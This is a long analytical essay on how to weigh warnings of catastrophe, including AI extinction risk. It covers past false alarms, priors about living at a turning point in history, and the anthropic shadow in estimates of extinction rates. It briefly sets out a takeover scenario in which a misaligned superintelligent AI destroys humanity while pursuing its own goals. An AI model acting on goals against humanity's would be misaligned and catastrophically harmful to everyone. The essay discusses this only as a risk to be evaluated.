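| Hansen and Tickner | 88 alleged cases of needless regulation | about a third real, about a third unsettled, 4 clear false alarms |

The figure of four is misleadingly low. Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if a regulator had acted and there was high confidence that the risk didn't exist. They excluded the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism and a scare about coffee and pancreatic cancer, because regulators had restricted neither the vaccine nor coffee. Both were false alarms in the ordinary sense. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored dangers, but the project had deliberately collected ignored dangers. The chapter's more useful result is that about a third of the cases people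 had put forward as examples of overreaction were real risks.

### False alarms that were reasonable warnings

The American swine flu scare of 1976 was one of the four clear false alarms. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the Spanish flu of 1918, and one died. As far as experts knew, a major epidemic had followed every previous new strain. The government set out to vaccinate the whole population. It had reached 40 million people when it suspended the programme because of reports linking the vaccine to a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner nevertheless doubt that the decision to vaccinate was wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died.

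Nine out of ten accurate warnings of a 10% risk should be followed by no disaster. If ten independent warnings each describe a real 10% risk, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten disasters will happen. If the true risk is only 1% each time, that chance is 90%. Ten warnings without a disaster are therefore only 2.6 times as likely if the risks were 1% as if they were 10%. This is a reason to lower one's estimate somewhat, but it falls far short of showing that the eleventh risk is negligible. The same record counts far more heavily against people who said disaster was certain, as some of the prophets on Landau-Taylor's list did.

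### Moral panics, mass death and extinction

Arguments from past scares often combine three kinds of prediction with very different records. Fears about coffee, cheap books and the internet were mostly about morals, minds and the social order. Many of these fears came true. Rulers feared that coffee houses would lead to revolt, and people who met in them did help to organise the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution. Writing did make it less important to memorise long poems, and machines did put textile workers out of work. These fears seem foolish now largely because most people think the changes were worth it. So the base rate for moral panics depends on whether we count every predicted effect that occurred or only the ones we regret.

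Predictions of mass death have a mixed record. The worldwide famines Ehrlich predicted didn't happen. But in 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through bombing. Landau-Taylor points out that civilisation survived and that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War. He adds that tanks, aircraft and other new weapons probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths. Baldwin was wrong about the scale and the weapon, but anyone who dismissed him as an alarmist would have been unprepared for a war that killed more people than any other in history.

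Landau-Taylor's list also includes untested predictions, such as the claim that an all-out nuclear war would end civilisation. He gives some good reasons to doubt this claim. For example, smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the upper atmosphere much faster than the nuclear-winter models implied. But that is inside-view evidence about how smoke behaves, so it doesn't add a failed prediction to the historical record.

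Predictions of human extinction have never come true, but as the blog Cold Button Issues points out, nobody would be left to record one that did. We would therefore see a record of only failed predictions whether or not such warnings were usually groundless.

Well-supported warnings of extinction are also much rarer than the argument suggests. Victorian doctors worried that jolting trains would drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers were alarmed about overhead wires after one killed a lineman in public, but there is little sign that anyone expected trains or electric light to kill everybody. In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists examined the idea and agreed there was no danger. Experts have not agreed that AI poses no danger of extinction. In the 2022 forecasting tournament,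 the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

### Rutherford's moonshine

People who worry about AI also have a favourite anecdote. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting that hopes of releasing atomic energy were "moonshine" (Otago Daily Times, *Splitting of the Atom*, 1933). In the usual version, which the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* repeats, Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street. The AI researcher Stuart Russell tells the story to warn people who are sure that superintelligent AI is impossible.

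Alexander liked this argument when he first heard it, but he concedes that it has the same flaw as the one about coffee. It relies on a single case, chosen because the expert was wrong. Experts have also said that perpetual motion is impossible, and they were right. The story can refute only a person who is completely certain, and to get a base rate we would need to know how often experts have called something impossible and how often somebody then did it.

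Reports of Rutherford's speech also differ. In one, he said only that nobody could use atomic energy with the means and knowledge of the time, which was true. In another, he thought people were unlikely ever to control it well enough for commercial use, which was false. Szilard later placed the episode in August, September or October. His chain reaction needed an element that releases two neutrons when it absorbs one, and he didn't know of any. His first candidate, beryllium, doesn't work, and the patent he applied for in 1934 relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had shown to exist. So Szilard may have had the outline of an answer within a day, but the idea became practical only when physicists discovered nuclear fission five years later, at the end of 1938.

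Another story about Szilard makes a better argument because it doesn't depend on how often experts are wrong. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, describes how Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him about chain reactions. When Rabi pressed him, Fermi explained that he meant a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote. Fermi's doubts were reasonable at the time and could have proved right, but a 10% chance of an atomic bomb was still worth taking seriously.

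### When to discount a warning

Mazur's cases offer some guidance on which warnings to trust. Warnings that began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were valid more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be valid if they appeared on their own than if the news was already full of other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference, so hype is not a reason to dismiss or believe a warning. One exception to these patterns was Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*. She was a writer with some scientific training rather than a working researcher, and her book came out soon after several other scares.

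Warnings about AI have features of both groups. Some come from researchers at universities and AI companies, others from campaigners, and all compete with many other worries about AI. It is also unclear whether patterns found in 31 health scares apply to a different kind of danger.

It makes sense to discount a warning that names no mechanism, because nobody can check it or distinguish it from the many vague fears that came to nothing. Naming a mechanism doesn't prove a warning right, since Ehrlich named one too, but it lets others look for a step that fails, as physicists did with the collider. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that AI could exterminate humanity, proposes a mechanism that Landau-Taylor summarises as follows. A sufficiently intelligent machine would destroy humanity while pursuing its own goals, unless researchers aligned those goals with human ones at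 the first attempt. Critics can question whether machines will have such goals, whether they could defeat human opposition and whether researchers really get only one attempt, but past scares, such as the one about coffee, don't help answer these questions.

Landau-Taylor's history is also a reason to be more sceptical of predictions about when a disaster will happen, even if the disaster is possible. A claim that a disaster is close needs its own evidence, and many earlier prophets had little. Landau-Taylor's view that the technology of 2026 is not especially close to destroying civilisation also needs such evidence, because the failure of Ehrlich's forecast for the 1970s has no bearing on what AI can do now.

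None of the counts justifies ignoring a warning just because it is about a new technology. Someone who had dismissed all 31 warnings that Mazur studied would have been wrong 18 times, including about asbestos and thalidomide.

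## The odds of living at a turning point in history

Some people dismiss dramatic claims about AI without looking at past warnings. They argue that a human life is short compared with history, so nobody should expect to be alive for history's most important moment. The writer Freddie deBoer used this argument in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024) against the historian Yuval Noah Harari and many others who expect AI to transform the world soon.

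deBoer takes humanity to be about 250,000 years old and gives it another 50,000 years. A life of 100 years is a tiny part of those 300,000, and he thinks it a very bad assumption that this part is special. He borrows the name from the Copernican principle in cosmology, which holds that humans are not privileged observers of the universe. He accepts that somebody could live at a special time. But he wants extraordinary evidence for it, because people are inclined to think that their own times matter.

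deBoer gives the share as 0.33%, but 100 years out of 300,000 is 0.033%. The slip doesn't matter much. The correct figure is ten times smaller, which if anything helps his case, and the main objection is to counting years in the first place.

DeBoer's own view of history shows the problem with his principle. He argues that progress has slowed since about 1970, and that electricity, sanitation, germ theory and the other advances made between about 1830 and 1970 matter far more than the iPhone. Those 140 years are about 0.05% of his 300,000 years. Someone who applied his principle in 1900 would have concluded that their own period was not particularly important, and by his account they would have been wrong.

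The analogy with Copernicus is also weak. Ćirković and Balbi (2019), in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, point out that astronomers can call a place typical because the universe looks much the same everywhere on the largest scales. But the universe changes over time, and nobody knows enough about the future to work out what an average time would look like. They compare assuming the present is typical to leaving a football match at half-time because the score is typical enough. They add that dropping the assumption doesn't show that our time is special.

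### Years, people or progress

Scott Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that the answer depends on what kind of event we mean. He based the argument loosely on one by the philosopher Toby Ord.

Human activity doesn't affect when asteroids strike, so the largest strike in human history is equally likely to fall in any year. DeBoer's method is therefore right for asteroids, and the chance that the largest strike falls in a given 100-year life is 0.03%.

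The greatest playwright in history is more likely to have lived at a time when more people were alive. About 7% of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now, a figure that deBoer also gives, so the chance that the greatest playwright is one of them is about 7%. The chance that the playwright is alive at some point during a person's whole lifetime is nearer 10%, because that also counts people who die or are born during it. The calculation assumes that a hunter-gatherer was as likely as anyone else to become the greatest playwright.

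Alexander thinks inventions, including dangerous ones, depend on technical and economic progress. He tried four measures of how much of that progress has happened during deBoer's life so far.

| Measure of progress | Share within deBoer's life so far |
|---|---|
| World output, in dollars | 66% |
| World output, in proportional growth | 20% |
| Productivity, in absolute terms | 35% |
| Productivity, in proportional growth | 15% |

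World output rose from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year in deBoer's lifetime, so two thirds of the total increase came in that period. Alexander prefers proportional growth, which counts every doubling equally. Measured by absolute growth, a tractor that raised a harvest from 10,000 bushels to 10,100 would matter more than the invention of farming, if farming raised it from 10 to 100. Alexander also used productivity because deBoer had argued that progress has slowed, and productivity figures show the slowdown. His best guess is that there is a 15% chance that the greatest single advance so far came in deBoer's lifetime.

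That figure is much better than 0.03% for this purpose, but it is less reliable than it looks. Alexander read the productivity shares off a published paper by eye. The output share depends on where the record starts. A tripling is 20% of all proportional growth only if output has tripled five times in total, which means that it started at about $0.5 trillion. If the record instead starts when a million people each lived on the equivalent of $500 a year, output started at $0.5 billion and has tripled about 11 times, so the share in deBoer's lifetime falls to 9%. Alexander also thinks that counting a whole lifespan rather than only the part lived so far could change his results by up to a factor of two or three.

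He also offers a quick check on deBoer's method. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the largest climate shock is happening now. Both fall within deBoer's lifetime. The first example is strong, and choosing the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 instead would make little difference. The second depends on how a climate shock is defined, because, as Alexander admits in a footnote, a larger change took place over several thousand years about 130,000 years ago.

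### From 15% to 30%

Alexander then estimates the chance of a "singularity", which he defines, following Robin Hanson, as an economic change on the scale of the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Such a change has happened twice. He reasons that if each had a 15% chance of falling in a given lifetime, the chance of one in ours is about 30%.

Doubling 15% to 30% slightly overstates the result, because the chance that at least one of two independent 15% events occurs is 1 − 0.85², or 28%. A more serious problem is that the 15% describes past progress, in a period that contained neither revolution. Using it as a forecast assumes that the years ahead will bring roughly as much proportional progress as deBoer's life has so far.

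The estimate also rests on the same two cases as Hanson's growth modes, and two cases leave the rate very uncertain. If revolutions occur at random, at a constant average rate per unit of progress, then observing two gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 7.2 for the average number expected over the same stretch of history. The chance of at least one in a period with 15% as much progress could then be anything from 4% to 66%.

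Alexander checks his 30% estimate by noting that the Industrial Revolution was three or four lifetimes ago, about the gap one would expect. But he measures that gap in years, a measure he has just rejected for such events. By that measure, more than a hundred lifetimes passed between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

So the 30% is a rough guess that doesn't show a third revolution is coming, though it does show that deBoer's 0.03% isn't the natural starting point. A sceptic who wants a low prior for a great economic change has to explain why such a change should be equally likely in every century, when the two known cases were so closely tied to technology.

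Alexander is less sure how to treat the end of the world. If it came tomorrow, 7% of all the people who ever lived would have been alive to see it, so being among them would not be absurdly unlikely. But 7% is not the chance that the world will end in our lifetime, since humanity might last for millions of years. He doesn't know how to calculate that chance, which philosophers had been arguing about for some time.

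### The hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", because humanity has gained the power to destroy itself and may soon be able to spread to other planets. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that this is probably false. He wants to know whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or invest it for their successors, so he defines influence as the expected good someone can do by spending a given amount directly. He then asks whether we are among the most influential people who will ever live in a civilisation with an enormous future.

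He sets his prior by treating each of us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If there are 5.4 million people in Scotland, the prior probability that a given Scot is among the 100 funniest is 100 in 5.4 million. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior probability that we are among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, that probability is far lower.

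MacAskill finds the belief that we live at the hinge of history "fishy" because he thinks a mistake in our reasoning would explain it better than its truth would. He compares it to a pack of cards dealt in perfect order, which makes us suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. Any other order is just as improbable after a shuffle, yet we believe our eyes when someone deals it. People in many periods have thought their own moment decisive. More than two thousand years ago Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin, urged him to unify China because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

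Another argument is that influence has grown with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival, and so would have done better to pass money on to us. If knowledge keeps growing, our successors will be better placed than we are.

This second argument is in tension with the first. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, points out that it implies that we are the most influential generation so far. At least 100 billion people have lived, so by MacAskill's method the prior probability of being among the million most influential people so far is at most one in 100,000. If evidence can overcome that prior, low priors of this kind are not decisive.

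MacAskill also concedes that we live in a rare period of rapid change, when people are more likely to come across a decisive technology. It must be rare because economic growth can't continue at anything like its present rate for 10,000 years. Even 2% a year would by then produce an impossibly large economy for every atom in the galaxy. He accepts that anyone who sees a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in such a period should see at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years or so around us. Spread evenly, that is 0.1% for each century, which is low but far higher than the prior he started from. In an earlier version, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), he put his own final estimate at between 0.1% and 1% and called it "very made-up".

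### Should early times get more weight?

Ord disputed the prior itself in a comment on MacAskill's 2019 post. He argued that extinction can happen only once, as can an event that fixes humanity's values for good, and that if one comes early, it prevents any later one. The chance that such an event first happens in a given century should therefore fall over time, instead of staying level until an arbitrary end date.

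Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of a first success after a run of failures. After 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens* without a decisive event, it gives about a one in 2,000 chance of one in the next century. He then counted people instead of centuries. He estimated that roughly a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%, or 2.5% with the variant of the rule he prefers. In his post, MacAskill had suggested one in 100,000 or one in a million.

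MacAskill replied that the rule gives silly answers to similar questions. The first person ever to live would have had to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person in history, even knowing that billions would follow. The probabilities don't add up either. If there will only ever be three people, the rule gives them a combined chance of

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4

of including the most influential person ever, though one of them has to be. In the later paper he calls the proposal a "red herring", and says that any reasons to expect more influence early on should count as evidence and not go into the prior.

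These are good objections to using Laplace's rule for "the most influential person", a title that somebody must hold. They don't apply to extinction, which may not happen while any of those three people is alive. The missing quarter is the chance that it doesn't happen in their lifetimes. Ord said he would use the rule only where one event rules out later ones or where the total population is unknown. He also thought MacAskill's prior was too strong, because it would make extinction in the next century almost impossible before anyone had looked at the risks.

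Ord's version also has a flaw, which he acknowledged. When time is counted in centuries, it gives humanity only a one in 2,001 chance of getting this far without a decisive event. Davidson found the same flaw when he applied the rule to AI research, and Ord suggested much the same fix, starting from a more realistic guess about how long the event would take. Suppose we had initially expected it to take a trillion lives to reach an even chance of the event. After 100 billion lives without it, the chance in the next five billion is 5/1,105, or about 0.5%, instead of 5%. So the prior could reasonably be ten times lower than Ord's, but it would still be thousands of times higher than one in a million.

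Part of the disagreement is about which claim needs a prior. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this is the last century and a 90% chance that a million more centuries follow, counting this one. If this is the last century, it is certain to be the most influential still to come, because there is no other. The prior that it is the most influential is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000,000, or just over 10%. It is a mistake to take the average length of the future, about 900,000 centuries, and conclude that the chance is one in 900,000. Mogensen makes the general form of this point in his reply to MacAskill. MacAskill's tiny figure applies only to the narrower claim that we are at the hinge of history *and* that a vast future follows. That claim bears on whether to invest, but its low probability is no reassurance about extinction.

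### The same improbability as a warning

*Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) had earlier shown that the same reasoning can lead to a much gloomier conclusion. The paper assumes that we really are unusually important, because we live at a time of high risk and can affect whether humanity survives it. That position is extraordinary if trillions of people follow us, but much less so if humanity dies out soon. Since the reasoning treats extraordinary positions as unlikely, it raises the probability we should assign to early extinction.

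He considers two possible totals for the number of people who will ever live, 100 billion and 100 trillion. In both cases, 10 billion live during the dangerous period and nobody else is as important. They make up 10% of the people in the short history and 0.01% of those in the long one, so finding ourselves among them is 1,000 times as likely if the future is short. Someone who began with a 5% probability of early extinction, or odds of 1:19, should move to odds of 1,000:19, or 98%.

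The argument resembles the older Doomsday Argument, which uses a person's place in the order of births to argue that humanity's future is likely to be short. Many philosophers reject the Doomsday Argument by adding the principle that a person is more likely to exist if many people ever exist, which exactly cancels the shift towards a short future. Mogensen argues that we can use this principle only once. It already cancels the evidence we get from knowing that we exist at this particular place and time, so it cannot also cancel the further evidence we get from knowing that we are important.

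It would be rash to accept a 98% chance of extinction on these grounds. The factor of 1,000 comes from the assumed size of the long future, so assuming a future a thousand times larger would raise the factor to a million without any new evidence of danger. The result also requires us to be confident that we are important. Mogensen leans towards giving up that confidence and supposes that people may have almost no power to change the long-run future. Supposing instead that the risk stays high forever doesn't help much, because at 15% a century humanity would have a better than even chance of dying out within 450 years.

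deBoer and Mogensen thus begin with the same improbability and give up different beliefs. deBoer concludes that our time is probably ordinary, while Mogensen's argument leaves a choice between a short future and very little influence. Probability alone can't settle which belief should go.

### Overcoming a one-in-a-million prior

Evidence can quickly overcome even a very low prior. If this century has a one in a million chance of being the turning point, the odds are 1:999,999. To reach 50%, we need evidence about a million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill thinks it is almost impossible for informal arguments to provide evidence this strong, and notes that a medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance multiplies the odds by only about three.

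People nevertheless obtain stronger evidence every day. Xu, in *Strong evidence is common*, imagines telling a stranger his name. Before he speaks, the odds that the stranger is talking to a Mark Xu are at best 1:1,000,000. Afterwards the stranger would probably accept a bet at 20:1 that his driving licence says so. The evidence has therefore multiplied the odds by

(20/1) ÷ (1/1,000,000) = 20,000,000.

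Three seconds of conversation can overcome a very low prior probability. When a man says his name is Mark Xu, he is almost certainly telling the truth, because hardly anyone with a different name would say that. Alexander gives a similar example, in which the prior probability of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but anyone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should stop relying on that number.

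*Weak Evidence is Common*, a reply to Xu, sensibly notes that evidence tends to be this strong when the prior is tiny and the sources are mostly honest, as with names. The feeling of living at a turning point is much less reliable. In his 2019 post, MacAskill guessed that people in at least one of the last hundred centuries would have had seemingly strong evidence of the same kind. If so, such evidence multiplies the odds by at most 100, which raises a prior of one in 100,000 only to about one in 1,000.

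Observations about the world can be better evidence than feelings if few other centuries have the observed feature. Suppose that exactly one of a million centuries is the turning point and that it is sure to have a certain feature. If 999 other centuries also have the feature, seeing it raises the probability that ours is the turning point to one in 1,000. If only nine others have it, the probability rises to 10%. Nuclear weapons set our century apart from nearly all earlier ones, but later ones may have them too. Machines that can outthink people could first arrive in only one century. Someone with good evidence that this was happening now, and that it would settle humanity's future, would have little reason to worry about the prior.

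One reader of deBoer's essay compared his method to quoting the accident rate for flights, about one in ten million, after a wing has come off the plane. The comparison is fair if there is similarly strong evidence that we are living at a turning point. deBoer thinks today's AI is mostly good for mediocre student essays and logos for fantasy football teams, and if that were true, his low prior would be hard to overcome. But the length of human history is not evidence for that claim about what AI can do.

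## Human survival so far and the frequency of catastrophes

People also argue that humanity will probably survive AI because it has survived ice ages, plagues and enormous volcanic eruptions over about 200,000 years. Their reference class is years of human existence, and the base rate of extinction is zero.

Humanity's survival so far limits how high the yearly risk of extinction can have been, and we can calculate that limit. It doesn't rule out extinction, just as 70 years without human-level AI don't rule out human-level AI.

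### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, considered all natural causes of extinction together, including unknown ones. They assumed that these causes add up to a constant yearly rate, μ. The probability that humanity survives for t years is then

e^(−μt).

Given that humanity has survived for t years, the likelihood of a constant annual extinction rate μ is e^(−μt). If the rate were 1 in 10,000 a year, the probability of surviving 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. If it were 1 in 100 million a year, survival over the same period would be almost certain.

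To get a bound, we choose the smallest likelihood we will accept and solve for μ. A likelihood of 1 in 10 gives μ = 2.3/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. A likelihood of one in a million gives μ = 13.8/200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the yearly risk of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. The bounds get tighter if we count from older fossils or from the origin of our genus, *Homo*.

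| Record of survival | Probably below | Almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (fossils from Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

A risk of 1 in 87,000 a year is about 0.1% a century. A likelihood of 1 in 10 is different from a 10% probability. The two are equal for someone who starts out treating all rates as equally probable, but someone with strong independent reasons to expect a high rate could still believe in one. The rate doesn't have to be constant, because the same calculation limits its average over the whole period.

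Other records fit these bounds. Species related to humans typically lasted between 600,000 and a million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. More than 99% of all species that ever lived are extinct, but those extinctions were spread over hundreds of millions of years. Even by the paper's highest estimate for mammals, a typical species has only a 1 in 560,000 chance of dying out in any year.

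Volcanic eruptions that throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material do happen more often than once in 87,000 years. A recent estimate is about once every 17,000 years. (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that this rate exceeds even their bound of 1 in 14,000, but it is slightly lower.) Such eruptions evidently don't have to threaten extinction. The largest of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

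The bounds cover only dangers that our ancestors also faced and that have not grown since. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress this limit and mention artificial general intelligence among the future risks that we should be slow to dismiss. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years is not evidence that the risk from AI is below 1 in 87,000 a year, because advanced AI did not exist during that time.

### The anthropic shadow

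The record could be biased even for natural dangers, because nobody could find a human extinction in our past. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that this observation selection effect leads us to underestimate the worst natural risks. They use "anthropic shadow" to mean the region of possible catastrophes that we could not observe because they would have prevented our existence.

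In one example, an eruption on the scale of Toba has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, about 500 would have no eruption in that time. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, 50%, is therefore 5.5 times the frequency in the survivors' records.

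If P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q the chance of surviving it, this ratio is

(1 − P + PQ) / Q.

Overconfidence in historical estimates of a catastrophe's probability grows without limit as humanity's chance of surviving it approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have "no confidence" in such estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone.

They expected the bias to matter most for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and other hazards whose frequency scientists estimate largely from traces on Earth. It matters much less where other evidence exists. For example, astronomers can use what they know about our part of the galaxy to estimate the chance that a black hole will destroy the Earth, and that knowledge doesn't depend on how long the Earth has lasted.

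### A bound from the Earth's late formation

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already looked for evidence that would avoid this bias. Physicists had answered fears about particle colliders by pointing out that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions in nature. Tegmark and Bostrom objected that the Earth's survival so far is no reassurance, since observers would find themselves on a surviving planet however few planets survived.

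For most of the feared disasters, we can check whether other planets have survived instead of relying on Earth's survival. No planet in the solar system has turned into a black hole, for instance. The exception is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see that it had destroyed another place before it reached them too.

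Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to put an upper bound on the rate of vacuum decay. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would survive that long, and almost all observers would live on planets that formed earlier.

Suppose half of all habitable planets form 4 billion years after the Big Bang and the other half form 9 billion years after it. If a disaster strikes each region once every billion years on average, a late planet is only 1/148 (e^(−5)) as likely as an early planet to produce observers. Fewer than 1% of observers would then live on late planets. If disasters instead strike once every 10 billion years on average, 38% would. Finding ourselves on a late planet is therefore evidence that disasters are rare.

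Tegmark and Bostrom used estimates of how many habitable planets formed at each date to conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that such disasters happen on average less than once every 1.1 billion years. Natural collisions of the dangerous kind are at least 1,000 times as frequent as those in colliders, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year. They added that their bound does not apply to disasters that only new technology makes possible, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes.

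### How long it takes for observers to appear

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also worried about the anthropic shadow. If a species needs a long time to develop science, then any species able to study its own past will find a long record of survival, even if most species like it died young. They tested four models of how early humans became "observers" in this sense:

- A single lucky step, such as a mutation that made language possible, has the same chance of happening every year.
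- A single step becomes more likely over time, for example because the population grows.
- Several steps have to happen in sequence.
- The change takes a fixed amount of time, and chance plays no part.

In the first model, the bias is largest when the lucky step is extremely improbable. The likelihood of a rate μ then rises from e^(−μt) to

(1 + μt) × e^(−μt).

The extra factor weakens the bound of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. Each bound stays within a factor of two of its original value, however long the step usually takes.

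Observer selection bias is limited because a species in great danger can produce observers only if it does so quickly. Suppose that species typically die out after 1,000 years and that the lucky step needed to produce observers typically takes a million years. A few species will still produce observers, but usually within about 1,000 years, so those observers will see a short history behind them. Our history is long, which is strong evidence that our ancestors were not in such danger.

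The second and third models give similar results unless they make early observers almost impossible. The third model needs about 16 steps to make a 200,000-year record typical at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000. The chance of completing all of those steps in the first 10,000 years is then less than one in a trillion.

The fixed-time model is the extreme case. If observers always need τ years, the first τ years of survival give no information, and the likelihood is e^(−μ(t − τ)). With a τ of 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years of our record count, and the bound weakens from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 2,200.

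Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid timetable implausible. Some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, but such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. Groups of the same species adopted it more than 100,000 years apart, so its timing was hardly fixed. Science in particular may still have been unable to arise much earlier, but their argument requires only a small chance that it could have.

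### Thomas's case against the shadow

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that we don't need to correct for the bias, even in the fixed-time model. He accepts that survivors' records contain too few eruptions on average. But survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and he shows that the two effects cancel.

We can check this by extending the eruption example. Suppose the record covers 11 periods of a million years each and contains one eruption, which people had a 10% chance of surviving. We want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 or 1/11.

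| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | Favours 1/11 by 281 to 1 |
| One eruption, given that people survived | 39% | 9.9% | Favours 1/2 by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | Favours 1/11 by 72 to 1 |

Someone who looks only at the second row will conclude that eruptions are more common than the record suggests, which is the anthropic shadow. But the first row favours the lower chance much more strongly, and the two rows together favour it by 72 to 1. We get the same ratio if we ignore the danger to humans and ask how likely one eruption in 11 periods would be under each hypothesis. Given that there was one eruption, people had a 10% chance of surviving it however common eruptions are, so their survival is no further evidence about the frequency.

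Thomas thinks the comparison with survivorship bias is misleading, though it seems to support the opposite conclusion. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are no evidence for the diet, because the researcher would have found ten centenarians anyway. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence.

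To decide which case resembles ours, Thomas imagines a Martian, Jill, who would be alive whatever happened on Earth. She studies Earth's geological record, sees that people have survived, and can clearly treat their survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, has the same evidence. The only difference is that he couldn't have observed a fatal eruption, and Thomas argues that evidence we could not have had doesn't change the weight of the evidence we do have.

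He finds the same mistake in the four models of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who took the existence of observers as given and asked what the length of the record added. But humanity's lasting long enough to produce observers is also evidence of a low extinction rate. Including that evidence brings the likelihood back to e^(−μt) in every model, so the original bounds need no adjustment. Tegmark and Bostrom could likewise have used the age of the universe directly, which would have raised their minimum interval between disasters from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence.

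### Replies and the choice of theory

*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) had made a similar argument using two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, point it at yourself, pull the trigger and survive. If survival gave you no information, you would have no reason to prefer the same gun for a second round. But the chance of surviving both rounds is about 50% if you keep the same gun and about 1 in 1,000 if you switch, since switching means using the dangerous gun once. A commenter who had defended the anthropic shadow withdrew the objection after discussing this example.

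Another objector proposed a game in which players draw balls from a jar and a red ball kills them. Only players who have never drawn a red ball survive to decide whether to draw again, so it seemed they would be systematically overconfident. The objector then simulated the game, found that ordinary Bayesian reasoning still gave the best strategy, and withdrew the objection too. The exchange appears under a forum post about Thomas's paper, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose, 2024).

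Two assumptions address how to reason about being one observer among many. The self-sampling assumption treats you as a random draw from the observers who actually exist. The self-indication assumption adds that you are more likely to exist if there are many observers, and philosophers use it against the Doomsday Argument. Thomas doesn't rely on either assumption, but others have checked what they imply.

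In an example from the discussion of Rose's post, the world has a yearly extinction risk of either 50% or 10%, with both equally likely at first. By Bayes' rule, someone who survives the first year should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 36%. If the world can last at most two years, the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions both give this answer. If it might last a third year, self-indication still gives 36%, but self-sampling gives 40% because it also applies part of the Doomsday Argument. Neither assumption leaves the probability at 50%, as a full anthropic shadow would.

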